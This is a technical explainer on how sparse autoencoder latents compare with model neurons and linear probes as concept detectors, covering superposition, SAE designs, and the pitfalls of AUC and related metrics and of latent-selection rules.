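# How sparse autoencoders compare with neurons and probes at detecting concepts

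## Neurons, probes and sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network trained on the internal activity of a larger one, usually a language model. It represents each snapshot of that activity as a combination of a few entries from a very long list. Researchers hope that each entry stands for something a person would recognise, such as Arabic script or the Golden Gate Bridge, and that the entries are easier to interpret than the model's own components.

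Researchers often measure how well a sparse autoencoder (SAE) detects a concept by collecting texts with and without the concept and testing how well one of the SAE's features separates the two groups. They then run the same test on a single neuron of the model or a linear probe (a simple classifier fitted to labelled examples). How good the SAE looks depends heavily on which of these it is compared with, because the detectors are built differently.

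### Activations, neurons and the residual stream

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, each layer computes a vector of numbers called the activation. Vision models do the same for patches of an image. Studies of larger models have mostly placed SAEs on the residual stream, the running vector that each layer reads from and adds to. Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google DeepMind that appears throughout this literature, has 26 layers and a residual stream with 2,304 coordinates, according to the Gemma Team's report *Gemma 2* (2024).

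A neuron is one coordinate of the intermediate vector computed by a layer's multilayer perceptron (MLP), a block that applies a nonlinear function to each coordinate of that vector separately. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, explain why the separate treatment matters with a thought experiment about word embeddings, the vectors that represent words. If all the embeddings are multiplied by an invertible matrix M, and the inverse of M is built into the weights that read them, the model computes exactly what it did before, even though the coordinates now hold different numbers. The design therefore doesn't distinguish the coordinates from any other direction in the space, and they put the residual stream in the same class. Mixing an MLP's neurons in this way before the nonlinear function would change the result, because the function acts on each coordinate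 separately. The design therefore gives some reason to expect a concept to line up with a neuron, but none to expect it to line up with a residual-stream coordinate.

Anthropic's *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* reports that the residual stream's coordinates are not quite arbitrary in trained models, and tentatively attributes this to Adam, a standard training algorithm that rescales its updates coordinate by coordinate. Even so, there is little reason to expect a single coordinate to track a concept, so a study that calls one a "neuron" is comparing SAEs with a weak alternative. "Unit" is the neutral word for any single number that serves as a detector, whether a neuron, a stream coordinate or an entry of an SAE's list.

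### Polysemanticity and superposition

Many neurons don't correspond to a single concept, even though there is a reason to expect them to. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) cites a neuron in the vision model Inception v1 that responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. In the one-layer language model studied in the paper, a single neuron responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Researchers call such a neuron polysemantic. It is a poor detector of Korean because a high activation may equally well indicate a citation.

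The leading explanation is the superposition hypothesis. It assumes that a model represents each feature of its input as a direction in activation space, so that an activation is roughly a weighted sum of the directions of the features present. An n-dimensional space can hold only n mutually perpendicular directions, but the number of *almost* perpendicular directions it can hold grows exponentially with n. The hypothesis holds that models use these extra directions to store more features than they have neurons. This causes interference, meaning that when one feature is present, others with nearby directions appear slightly present too. If each feature is rare, however, any two are seldom present at once, and a nonlinear function can filter out the faint false signals.

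Elhage and colleagues showed the effect in small networks that had to store five features in two dimensions. When the features were common, the network gave each of the two most important ones its own dimension and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, the network stored four of them as two pairs of opposite directions, and at 90% it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon. Elhage and colleagues think it is very unclear how much of this carries over to real networks.

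Neurons can also become polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several features, without superposition. Bricken and colleagues illustrate this with a single neuron that is either on or off and four mutually exclusive, equally common features, each of which calls for a different next token. If the neuron responds only to the first feature, the model predicts perfectly a quarter of the time and otherwise guesses among three tokens, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, about 0.8. If the neuron responds to two of the features, the model always guesses between two tokens, and the loss falls to ln 2, about 0.7. This persuaded them that redesigning models to avoid superposition would not produce neurons that each respond to one feature, and that researchers would do better to decompose ordinary models after training.

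How polysemantic neurons are also depends on the range of activity one examines. In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) compared neurons with the entries of transcoders, relatives of SAEs that predict an MLP's output from its input. Neurons were about as easy to interpret as transcoder entries on the texts where each unit was most active, but noticeably harder on texts drawn from the whole range of activity. A detection score can be sensitive to that wider range because it ranks ordinary examples as well as extreme ones.

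### How a sparse autoencoder works

If an activation is a sum of a few directions out of a great many, one can try to recover the directions and the amount of each. This means working out tens of thousands of unknown amounts from a few thousand numbers, which is feasible only if nearly all of the amounts are zero. SAEs are built on that assumption.

An SAE has two steps. Write x for an activation with n coordinates. The encoder turns it into a longer vector z with m entries, the sparse code:

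z = σ(E x + b)

Here E is a matrix of m rows, b is a vector of offsets, and σ is a function that sets most entries to zero. The decoder then tries to rebuild the activation from the code:

x̂ = D z + c = c + z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + z_m d_m

The columns d₁, d₂, … of the matrix D are directions in activation space. Each entry of z is a latent. Each latent has one of these directions, which it contributes to the reconstruction, and the encoder determines when the latent is active. Many papers call latents "features" instead. *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024), a release of open SAEs for the Gemma 2 models, uses "latent" because "feature" also refers to the meaningful directions that the model itself is thought to use. Researchers disagree about whether latents correspond to those directions.

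Training adjusts E, D, b and c over millions or billions of activations so as to make a loss small. In the original version the loss is

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is the sum of the absolute values of the entries of z, weighted by λ, so a latent should be active only if it reduces the reconstruction error by more than it adds to the penalty. The penalty pulls all latent values towards zero, including those that should be large. An SAE could also reduce the penalty without making z sparser, by shrinking the entries of z and lengthening the columns of D to compensate. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) prevents this by multiplying the size of each entry by the length of its column in D before adding them up.

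Other designs control sparsity more directly. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) used a top-k rule in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*. The encoder keeps the k largest entries and sets the rest to zero, and the loss is the reconstruction error alone. The BatchTopK variant applies the limit across a batch of tokens, so some tokens can have more active latents than others. In the JumpReLU design, which Lieberum and colleagues used, each latent has its own learned threshold and stays at zero below it.

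An SAE's dictionary width, m, is its number of latents, and its L0 is the average number of latents active on one token. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B with 73,728 latents, or 32 for every residual coordinate, and an L0 between 80 and 320. At an L0 of 160, about one latent in 460 is active on a given token. Templeton and colleagues trained SAEs with up to about 34 million latents on Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet, with fewer than 300 active per token, though roughly 65% of the 34 million were never active in a sample of ten million tokens.

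One of Bricken and colleagues' latents was active mostly on Arabic script. Arabic script made up 0.13% of the tokens in their data, but 81% of the tokens on which this latent was active and 98% of those on which it was strongly active. The latent was inactive on several instances of the Arabic prefix "al-", where another Arabic latent was active instead. A classification test would count these misses as errors, along with the latent's false alarms, which were rare at high activations.

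### Linear probes

A linear probe is a much simpler device. It is a classifier, usually logistic regression, that takes a weighted sum of the activation's coordinates and converts it into a probability:

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w · x + a)))

A probe is trained on activations labeled 1 where the concept is present and 0 where it is absent. Training picks the weights w and the offset a that best fit the labels. On Gemma-2-2B's residual stream, the probe has 2,304 weights and can use any direction in the space, whereas a neuron or a latent is limited to the one direction or rule it already has.

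The basic difference between probes and SAEs is that only probes need labels for training. Each probe needs a concept named in advance and its own set of labelled examples, whereas an SAE's loss doesn't refer to concepts at all. But training an SAE produces 73,728 unnamed latents, which someone must then describe or search. Describing a latent usually means showing a language model the texts on which it is most active and asking what they have in common. Searching for a particular concept usually means comparing each latent's average value on positive and negative examples, which requires labels. Most of the published comparisons therefore used labels to choose the latent, though not to train the SAE.

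### Why reconstruction error does not settle the matter

The obvious measure of an SAE is its training loss, and for some time researchers judged new designs mainly by how well they reconstructed activations at a given L0. Few researchers thought this was enough. Bricken and colleagues looked for a single reliable measure and reported finding none that was satisfactory, and Templeton and colleagues called the loss only a proxy for interpretable features that explain the model's behaviour.

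An SAE could have the lowest possible reconstruction error and L0 and still explain nothing. Gao and colleagues point out that an infinitely wide SAE could reconstruct every activation perfectly with one active latent per token, by having a latent for every point in the space.

Training an SAE for sparsity can also lead it to divide the world into the wrong concepts. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) describe this problem, called feature absorption, in *SAEBench*, a suite of tests for SAEs. Every pig is a mammal, so an SAE with separate latents for "pig" and "mammal" needs both on a text about pigs. If the "pig" latent also carries the mammal information, the SAE needs one fewer active latent, which improves the loss. The "mammal" latent then looks like a mammal detector but doesn't activate on pigs.

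Korznikov and colleagues tested whether SAEs that reconstruct data well also recover its true features, using artificial data whose features they knew. They made 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space, built each data point from about 20 of them, and gave the SAEs the correct width and L0. When some directions were much more common than others, as seems to be the case in real models, all four designs they tried explained about 71% of the variance. Despite these similar scores, the top-k design recovered 43% of the true directions and the other three only 7 to 9%, nearly all of them among the most frequent. The artificial features occurred independently of one another, unlike real ones, and Korznikov and colleagues expect recovery to be even harder with more realistic data.

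Nobody can run this check on a real language model, because nobody has the list of true directions. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, conclude that SAEs should be tested against good alternatives on a task that is hard to fake, and this is the main reason researchers turned to classifying concepts. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, audited six SAE measures and judged a version of this task with 113 datasets the most reliable, although it was still poor at distinguishing close variants of the same SAE design.

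### The concept classification task and three claims

A concept-detection task usually consists of a set of positive texts, a set of negative texts, and a score for how well a detector separates them. Kantamneni and colleagues assembled 113 such datasets, covering concepts such as whether a headline ran on the front page, whether a tweet is happy, and whether a name belongs to a basketball player. The texts run from 5 to 1,024 tokens, and the detector takes the activation at the last token as input. The score is AUC, the probability that a random positive example ranks above a random negative one. Gao and colleagues had earlier used 61 datasets in a similar way, fitting a one-variable classifier to each latent and keeping the best.

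Researchers cite results on concept detection to support three different claims, and a result that is relevant to one may be barely relevant to another.

The oldest claim is that single latents are better units than single neurons. Bricken and colleagues said their paper's most important claim was that SAEs extract features "significantly more monosemantic than neurons". The fair test compares one latent with one neuron, using the same data and the same freedom to choose the best of each. Gao and colleagues found that single latents did much better than single channels of the residual stream. This is a weaker result than beating neurons would be, because the model's design gives those channels no special status.

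Some researchers have also hoped that latents would make better classifiers than probes on the full activation, which are a far stronger baseline. An SAE computes its latents from the activation, so they cannot contain any information that the activation lacks, and they probably contain less because reconstruction is imperfect. Any advantage must therefore come from how the latents arrange the information. Kantamneni and colleagues thought an advantage was plausible where labels are few, unbalanced or partly wrong. If one latent tracks the concept, a classifier trained on the latents has little left to learn, whereas a probe must still find a direction among thousands of coordinates. Better performance than probes would show that latents are useful for prediction, but it would not show whether the model itself uses them. Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) emphasize this distinction throughout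 *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, their survey of 138 studies.

*Position* (Peng, Movva and colleagues, 2026) bases its case for SAEs on the claim that they reveal concepts nobody had named. It accepts that simple baselines have beaten SAEs in large tests on known concepts, but argues that those tests don't address questions such as which concepts predict the engagement that a news headline gets. The answer may be a familiar concept, such as surprise, but a researcher who doesn't know to look for it can't label examples of it or train a probe. The classification task tests the claim about unnamed concepts only indirectly, because someone had to name every concept in the test set before anyone could sort the texts.

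## What an AUC score measures

A detector gives each text a score, and getting a yes-or-no answer requires choosing a threshold. The true positive rate is the share of positive texts that score above the threshold, and the false positive rate is the share of negative texts that do. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the first rate against the second as the threshold falls from the highest score to the lowest. AUC is the area under this curve. A perfect detector has an AUC of 1, and random guessing gives 0.5 on average.

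### Counting pairs

Suppose a detector gives three positive texts the scores 9, 6 and 3, and four negative texts the scores 7, 4, 2 and 1. As the threshold falls, the curve rises by 1/3 each time the threshold passes a positive text's score and moves right by 1/4 each time it passes a negative text's score. The four moves to the right happen at heights of 1/3, 2/3, 1 and 1, so the area under the curve is ¼ × (1/3 + 2/3 + 1 + 1) = 0.75.

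Counting pairs gives the same number. Three positives and four negatives make 12 pairs. The positive with a score of 9 ranks above all four negatives, the one with 6 above three, and the one with 3 above two, so 9 of the 12 pairs are in the right order. The two methods agree because the height of the curve at each move to the right is the share of positives that rank above that negative. Statisticians call the number of correctly ordered pairs the Mann-Whitney U statistic, and AUC is U divided by the total number of pairs.

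AUC depends only on the order of the scores, so changing the 9 to 900 would leave it at 0.75. *Receiver Operating Characteristic (ROC) Curves* (2018) lists this property as one reason AUC is popular. It is convenient here because neurons, latents and probes produce numbers on different scales. However, AUC doesn't show how well a detector works at any particular threshold, or whether texts to which a probe assigns a probability of 0.9 are positive 90% of the time.

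### Latents that are zero on most texts

A latent is zero on most inputs, so many pairs of texts are tied at zero, and by convention a tie counts as half a correct pair. Suppose a latent is active on a share r of the positives and a share f of the negatives, and that only being active or inactive counts. A random pair is in the right order with probability r(1 − f), when the positive activates the latent and the negative doesn't. It is tied with probability rf + (1 − r)(1 − f). Therefore

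AUC = r(1 − f) + ½[rf + (1 − r)(1 − f)] = ½ + (r − f)/2

*ROC and AUC with a Binary Predictor* (Muschelli, 2019) proves the same result for yes-or-no medical tests and shows how much the AUC can depend on how ties are counted. In a small example, the AUC is 0.604 if ties count as half and 0.364 if they count as zero. Two commands in the statistics package Stata returned these two values for the same data.

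With r = 0.60 and f = 0.01, the formula gives an AUC of 0.795. About 59% of pairs are in the right order, 0.4% are in the wrong order, and 40% are ties. Taking activation strength into account would change the AUC by at most 0.003, because it can only break ties in pairs where both texts activate the latent, and these make up 0.6% of all pairs.

If a latent is almost never active on negatives, its AUC is close to (1 + r)/2, where r is the fraction of positives that activate it. To reach an AUC of 0.95, it must activate on about 90% of positives. Feature absorption therefore lowers AUC, for example by leaving a "mammal" latent inactive on texts about pigs.

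A latent can also get a high AUC by being active on the negative examples, since a one-variable classifier can give it a negative weight. Kantamneni and colleagues looked for the best single latent for each of their tasks in an SAE with about 131,000 latents, trained on Gemma-2-9B. For telling whether a historical figure was male, they found a latent that had an AUC of 0.892 and was automatically described as "references to female individuals".

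A linear probe with an AUC of 0.90 can detect fewer positives at a low false positive rate than the latent with an AUC of 0.795. If the probe's scores follow normal distributions with the same variance for positives and negatives, an AUC of 0.90 puts the two averages √2 × 1.28, or about 1.81, standard deviations apart. A threshold that only 1% of negatives exceed is then 2.33 standard deviations above the negative average and about 0.51 above the positive average. Only about 30% of positives exceed that threshold, while the latent detects 60% of positives at the same false positive rate.

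The probe needs a false positive rate of about 6% to detect 60% of positives. Its advantage is at higher false positive rates, and at 20% it detects 83%. The latent has only one real operating point, so it can't be set to a 20% false positive rate. Software usually draws a straight line from that point to the top right corner of the plot, but Muschelli warns that this line gives a false impression of which thresholds are available. Someone screening millions of messages would probably prefer the latent, and someone who can tolerate many false alarms would prefer the probe. Researchers who know which range matters can report a partial AUC, the area under the curve up to a chosen false positive rate.

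### Base rates

Neither rate on a ROC curve depends on how common the concept is, but the usefulness of a detector does. Precision is the share of flagged texts that are really positive. If a share π of all texts are positive,

precision = πr / (πr + (1 − π)f)

The same latent has an AUC of 0.795 whether 10% or 0.1% of texts are positive, but its precision falls from 87% to about 6%. In 1,000 texts with 10% positive, it is active on 60 of the 100 positives and 9 of the 900 negatives. In 100,000 texts with 0.1% positive, it is again active on 60 of the 100 positives, but also on 999 of the 99,900 negatives.

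*Systemic Methodological Dysfunction in Statistical Research for Clinical Decisions* (2026) objects to the use of ROC curves in medicine because a doctor needs the probability that a patient with a positive result is ill, whereas the curve gives the rates of positive results among patients already known to be ill or well. Its author knows of no use of the curve that coherently informs clinical decisions. In *On Fixing the Right Problems in Predictive Analytics*, Baker, Bosch and colleagues (2024) respond to an earlier critique by arguing that many of its complaints would apply to any single metric, and they defend AUC as one measure among several. Their defence fits concept detection reasonably well when the aim is to compare representations, but it is weaker when a paper presents a high AUC as evidence that a latent would make a good monitor.

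F1 is a common alternative to AUC that takes base rates into account. It is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, where recall is another name for the true positive rate. The table shows F1 for the latent and the probe from the example, using the threshold that maximizes the probe's F1.

| Share of texts that are positive | Latent's precision | Latent's F1 | Probe's best F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
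| 50% | 98% | 0.75 | 0.82 |
| 10% | 87% | 0.71 | 0.56 |
| 0.1% | 6% | 0.10 | 0.10 |

The probe is better on balanced data, the latent is better when 10% of texts are positive, and neither is much use when 0.1% are. Changing the metric therefore doesn't help much if the test set has the wrong base rate. Benchmarks often contain equal numbers of positives and negatives, as in Kantamneni and colleagues' standard condition, but many concepts a latent might represent are far rarer.

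### Precision-recall curves

A precision-recall curve plots precision against recall at every threshold, and the area under it is usually called AUPRC. Saito and Rehmsmeier (2015) argue in *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot* that ROC plots can mislead when positives are rare, because readers misjudge what a low false positive rate means. For example, the 999 false alarms above come from a false positive rate of only 1%. Many researchers have concluded that AUPRC is the better measure for imbalanced data.

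McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, reject that conclusion. They write both areas as averages over the positive examples. If t is the score of a random positive and FPR(t) is the share of negatives that score higher, then

AUC = 1 − E[FPR(t)]

AUPRC = 1 − (1 − π) E[FPR(t) / P(score > t)]

Unlike AUC, AUPRC has a denominator, the share of all examples that score above t. Because that share is small near the top of the ranking, swapping a negative with the positive just below it improves AUPRC more there, while the same swap improves AUC equally anywhere. McDermott and colleagues conclude that the choice between the two should depend on which mistakes matter, and that the rarity of positives doesn't settle it. They searched over 1.5 million papers and found that authors often stated the usual rule, to prefer AUPRC when positives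 are rare, without a citation or credited it to papers that don't argue for it.

In a simulation with two groups, one with 5% positives and the other with 1%, tuning a model for AUPRC mainly helped the first group. In a more realistic version of the simulation, it also made the ranking within the second group worse. Something similar could happen in a concept test that mixes languages or types of document. The SAE with the best AUPRC might be the one that works best on the languages or document types where the concept is most common.

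According to *Resolving power* (2023), AUC and AUPRC always rank two detectors the same way if one detector's curve lies on or above the other's throughout. They can disagree when the curves cross, as the latent's and the probe's do, and AUPRC then favors the detector that is better at low false positive rates. AUPRC estimates are also imprecise when the sample is small or has few positives, which limits their use on many concept datasets.

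### How AUC can miss a second meaning

AUC has a more serious weakness as evidence that latents are more monosemantic than neurons, because a unit can score almost perfectly on one concept while responding just as often to another. Suppose a unit is active on every Korean text, on every academic citation and on nothing else, and that each kind makes up 0.1% of all texts. Its AUC as a Korean detector is 0.9995, since r is 1 and f is about 0.001. But only half of the texts that activate it are Korean, so its precision at the natural base rate is 50% and its F1 is 0.67.

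Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025) tested metrics for this kind of failure in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*. They took units in vision and language models that had a matching concept, and randomly removed half of the concept's labels. Each unit was then active on about twice as many examples as were still labeled with its concept, so a good metric should give a lower score. They counted a score as lower if it dropped by more than 0.001 on a scale from 0 to 1. The version of AUC used to score latents, which they call "inverse AUC", dropped by that much for only 53% of units, while F1 did so for 94%. They attribute most such failures to rare concepts and mention SAEs as a case where units are designed to activate rarely.

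Oikarinen and colleagues also tested 17 metrics on neurons whose function they knew, such as the output neurons of image classifiers. They used each metric to score every pairing of a neuron with a concept, then measured how well the scores separated the correct pairings from the others, on a scale where 1 is perfect. Ordinary correlation between activation and concept reached 0.88, F1 0.81, and inverse AUC 0.76.

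However, switching to F1 on a balanced test set would not reveal the citations. A random sample of 1,000 negatives would contain about one citation, so the unit's precision would look close to perfect. To find the second meaning, a researcher needs either a very large sample at the natural base rate or negatives chosen because they activate the unit.

### Small differences and sampling error

The same difference in AUC matters more when scores are close to 1, as many in this literature are. A detector with an AUC of 0.98 puts 2% of pairs in the wrong order, and one with 0.99 makes half as many errors. Between 0.70 and 0.71, the errors fall only from 30% to 29%.

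Tasks on which the baseline already has a near-perfect AUC also shrink the average gain from a better method. In a sample of 60 datasets from Kantamneni and colleagues, ordinary logistic regression on the last token scored 1.000 at detecting the phrases "living room", "social security" and "credit card", so no other method could beat it on those tasks. It scored 0.750 at detecting whether a historical figure was a politician. If half the tasks in a benchmark are like the first three, a gain of 0.02 on the other half raises the average by only 0.01.

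A single text can have a large effect on an AUC near 1. A test set with 50 positives and 50 negatives has 2,500 positive-negative pairs. If a detector ranks everything perfectly except one positive, which it places below all the negatives, 50 pairs are wrong and the AUC is 0.98. That text may be mislabeled.

The standard error of a sparse latent's AUC follows from the formula for r and f:

SE = ½ √( r(1 − r)/n₊ + f(1 − f)/n₋ )

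where n₊ and n₋ are the numbers of positives and negatives. Kantamneni and colleagues had at least 100 test examples per dataset and 1,945 on average. With 50 of each kind, the latent with an AUC of 0.795 has a standard error of 0.035, and a 95% interval runs from about 0.73 to 0.86. With 1,945 examples split evenly, the interval is about 0.016 on either side. Choosing the best of thousands of latents on the same texts adds an upward bias that these intervals don't include.

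Probes and neurons need a more general formula because they have graded scores. Each text belongs to many pairs, so 2,500 pairs contain much less information than 2,500 independent observations. *Machine Learning Classifiers Do Not Improve the Prediction of Academic Risk* (2018) uses a formula from the statistician Donald Bamber that accounts for both shared texts and ties. When two detectors classify the same texts, they share some random errors, so an interval for the difference between their AUCs is more informative than two separate intervals.

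### Averaging over related tasks

Large benchmarks reduce noise by averaging over many datasets, but the datasets are not all independent. The 113 used by Kantamneni and colleagues include three New York boroughs, three US states, three American time zones and three topics from one news collection. An SAE that represents American places well would score well on several of these. If the 113 datasets formed 60 groups of similar size, with scores rising and falling together within each group, treating the datasets as independent would make a confidence interval about a quarter too narrow.

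*Decoder-Preserving Sparse Autoencoders* (Deshpande, 2026) allowed for this in a small pilot experiment. The paper introduces an SAE whose loss includes a penalty when linear probes fitted to its reconstructions make different predictions from probes fitted to the original activations. The pilot compared one such SAE with an ordinary one matched in reconstruction error and sparsity, both trained on the small open model Pythia-160M. Each probe could use five latents. Deshpande sorted 113 labelled tasks into 60 families, averaged the results within each family, and resampled whole families 10,000 times to obtain an interval.

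The new SAE did slightly worse, with an average difference in AUC of −0.0039 (95% interval −0.0069 to −0.0012). Deshpande repeated the probe fitting with ten random seeds, and all ten averages were negative, between −0.0066 and −0.0009. But the new SAE was ahead in 29 of the 60 families.

All ten seeds used the same two trained SAEs, so their agreement shows only that the result doesn't depend on randomness in fitting the probes. It doesn't show whether the result would hold if the SAEs were trained again, and Deshpande treats the result as specific to this pair. The interval has the same limitation, because it reflects variation between families and not between training runs. The split of 29 to 31 is probably the most useful number for someone with a new concept to detect, because it suggests that the choice between the two SAEs hardly matters.

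### What the negatives leave out

The share f depends on which negatives the researcher collects. A latent might be active on 95% of athletes' names, whatever their sport, and on 1% of ordinary web texts. As a detector of basketball players, it would have an AUC of 0.97 against web texts and 0.50 against other athletes. Kantamneni and colleagues used other athletes as negatives for this concept, and their best latent scored 0.943. That is much better evidence that the latent detects basketball players than the same score against web texts would be.

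A false positive rate of zero on the test set doesn't show that a latent never activates on other negative texts. If none of 1,000 random negatives activates it, the true rate could still be as high as 0.3% at the usual 95% confidence level, or 3,000 false positives in a million texts.

Positives and negatives may also differ in ways nobody intended. In the SAE that Kantamneni and colleagues examined, latent 106376 has an automatic description about mathematical or programming notation, but it was the best single latent for four tasks unrelated to notation. It scored 1.000 on a task whose name suggests the label is whether a text is short, and 0.990, 0.988 and 0.991 on three topics from the AG News collection. The researchers concluded that it was classifying texts by their length and listed it as spurious.

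On the first task, the label may refer to length itself. The other three scores must reflect a flaw in the data, because no single number could have separated all three topics if the negatives for each had been stories on the other two. One topic could rank at the top and another at the bottom, but the third would fall in between. The positives and negatives must therefore have differed in some way common to all three tasks, plausibly in length. Since the three results come from one collection, they are evidence of one flaw rather than three.

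When a latent's description doesn't match its score, the description may be wrong rather than the data. Another latent scored 0.989 at recognising places in Italy, although its description reads "names of researchers and scientific authors". Kantamneni and colleagues think that this latent does respond to Italian concepts and that the description is wrong. AUC is equally high in both cases, so only inspecting the texts can show whether the description or the dataset is wrong.

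Even careful inspection can mislead if all the texts come from one source. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) read the sentences that most activated individual units of BERT, an early language model from Google, in each of four datasets. Unit 221 seemed to have a clear meaning in each dataset, but the meaning changed from one to the next. On average, a unit showed 2.5 distinct patterns across the four datasets. Random directions in the activation space behaved the same way.

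Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute the illusion partly to the geometry of BERT's activations and partly to the fact that any text collection covers only a narrow slice of possible English sentences. The units they called neurons were coordinates of the final layer's output, which are more like residual-stream coordinates than MLP neurons. They looked at the sentences that activated each unit most and did not compute AUC, but the problem of narrow collections applies to classification tests too. If the positives and negatives both come from news headlines, the test can't be used to find out what else activates the unit in computer code or fiction. Repeating the test with negatives from several sources would be an easy precaution.

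### Decoding a concept and using it

Even if a latent passes all these checks and detects its concept reliably in every kind of text, the model may not use the latent, or even the concept. An AUC only compares activations with labels that a researcher supplied, and its calculation doesn't involve the rest of the model.

Rotating a model's activations can change what its later layers compute without changing what a probe can predict. If every activation is rotated in the same way, a probe trained on the rotated activations can learn correspondingly rotated weights and make exactly the same predictions. The later layers can't adjust because their weights are fixed. Deshpande proves the part about probes for ridge regression, a form of linear regression that penalises large weights. Two sets of activations with the same number of coordinates give identical ridge predictions for every possible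 label exactly when one is a rotation or reflection of the other.

Deshpande trained three pairs of SAEs on GPT-2 small, each pair with one ordinary SAE and one trained with the extra loss term. The extra term reduced the disagreement between probes on the original and reconstructed activations by 10.6 to 11.4%, without reducing reconstruction quality. When Deshpande replaced the model's original activations with the reconstructions, the SAEs trained with the extra term kept its predictions on ordinary web text slightly closer to the original ones than the ordinary SAEs did.

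The result was different on a standard test in which the model must choose which of two names correctly completes a sentence. Without an SAE, GPT-2 was right on 99.66% of the prompts. In all three pairs, its accuracy was between 0.9 and 2.4 percentage points lower with reconstructions from the new SAE than with those from the ordinary one. The new SAEs' reconstructions were easier for new probes to read but less useful to the model on this task.

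## Choosing which latent to score

A trained SAE's latents don't come with labels showing which of them, if any, represents a concept such as Korean text or basketball players. Researchers therefore have to pick a latent before they can compute an AUC, and the choice can matter more than the quality of the SAE. In one widely used benchmark, two ways of picking latents give average AUCs of 0.695 and 0.917 on the same test texts.

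### Three selection rules

The quickest rule takes the latent whose average value differs most between positive and negative training examples. If zᵢ(x) is the value of latent i on example x, T₁ is the set of positives and T₀ the set of negatives, the rule picks the i with the largest

| mean of zᵢ(x) over T₁ − mean of zᵢ(x) over T₀ |

Kantamneni and colleagues used this rule to shortlist latents for each task. Because the rule uses an absolute value, a latent that is active mainly on the negatives can also qualify.

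The rule depends on the scale of each latent, so it can choose a worse detector. Suppose latent A has the value 2 on 60% of positives and 1% of negatives, and 0 otherwise. Its averages differ by 1.18 and its AUC is about 0.795. Latent B is active on every text, with an average of 30 on positives and 28 on negatives and a standard deviation of 10. The rule selects B because its averages differ by 2, but B's AUC is only about 0.56 if its values are normally distributed. *Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model* (2026), which applies an SAE to a model of particle-physics data, reports a similar case. The latent with the largest difference in averages was active on many events and not selective, so it was not accepted as a detector.

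A second rule is to compute every latent's AUC on the training examples and keep the latent with the highest. This ignores scale and optimises the same metric used in the test. Some researchers do the same with a different score. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) picks the latent with the best F1. *MAxBench* (2026) turns each latent into a yes-or-no detector at several thresholds and uses the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is the ordinary correlation between two yes-or-no variables.

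The third rule is to choose the latent whose machine-written description best matches the concept. This requires no labelled examples of the concept, but a mistake in the description can lead the researcher to choose the wrong latent.

Rumbelow (2026), in *Exemplar Partitioning for Mechanistic Interpretability*, distinguishes methods that use labels to build a detector from methods that use labels only to choose one that was built without them. Choosing one of 16,384 latents takes at most 14 bits of information from the labels (2¹⁴ = 16,384), however many examples there are. A linear probe on Gemma-2-2B adjusts 2,304 weights to fit the same labels. A latent picked by mean difference or AUC therefore receives much less supervision than a probe, but more than a latent picked by its description.

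### k-sparse probing

Many papers select latents by k-sparse probing, which Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, developed for the neurons of language models. The usual version has four steps:

1. Run the model on labelled texts, record the value of every unit, and set some texts aside for testing.
2. Score each unit separately on the training texts, for example by its difference in averages.
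3. Keep the k units with the highest scores.
4. Fit a logistic regression to those k units and measure its performance on the test texts.

Scoring units separately is a shortcut, since the best pair need not consist of the two best single units. But 73,728 latents form about 2.7 billion pairs, and the number of possible sets grows rapidly with k. Gurnee and colleagues recommend the difference in averages when speed matters most, and offer two slower alternatives. Adaptive thresholding fits a probe to many units, drops those with the smallest weights, and refits until k remain. Optimal sparse probing can find a provably optimal set, but only for small k. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* adds latents one at a time, removing what each one explains before choosing the next, which avoids filling the set with near-duplicates.

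With k = 1, the regression has one weight and one offset. The offset doesn't change the order of the texts, and the weight can only keep or reverse it, so the probe's AUC is the latent's own AUC or 1 minus that value. The test therefore shows whether a single latent tracks the concept. With k = 128, the probe can combine latents to detect a concept that no single latent represents. For example, it could detect athletes by adding latents for goalkeepers, quarterbacks and sprinters and subtracting one for coaches. A high score then shows that a small part of the dictionary contains the information, which is a weaker claim about interpretability than finding a single latent that tracks the concept.

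Gurnee and colleagues found an extreme case when they looked for neurons that detect false factual statements. Probes that used few neurons did badly, and performance kept improving until they used about 1,024, with 90% accuracy in the best layer. They suspected that the probe was detecting a diffuse pattern of confusion caused by unexpected words, rather than a feature for falsehood.

SAE latents show the same trend on a smaller scale. Kantamneni and colleagues found that average AUC rose with k, and used k = 16 for probes that a person could inspect and k = 128 for performance. Chanin tested one Gemma Scope SAE with about 65,000 latents on the 113 datasets and found an average accuracy of 0.763 with one latent and 0.800 with five. On SAEBench's older, five-dataset version of the test, the figures were 0.722 and 0.852.

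The older version is also much noisier at k = 1. Chanin repeated each test on the same SAE with different random seeds and calculated that two single-run scores must differ by 0.035 on the older version, and by 0.004 on the 113 datasets, before the difference is reliable. When he compared close variants of one SAE design, the older version tended to rank them in opposite orders at k = 1 and k = 10, with a rank correlation of −0.4. Two papers that each report only one value of k could therefore favour different SAEs if they choose different values.

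Setting k = 1 is appropriate for testing whether latents are better units than neurons, and larger values are appropriate for testing whether latents make good inputs to a classifier.
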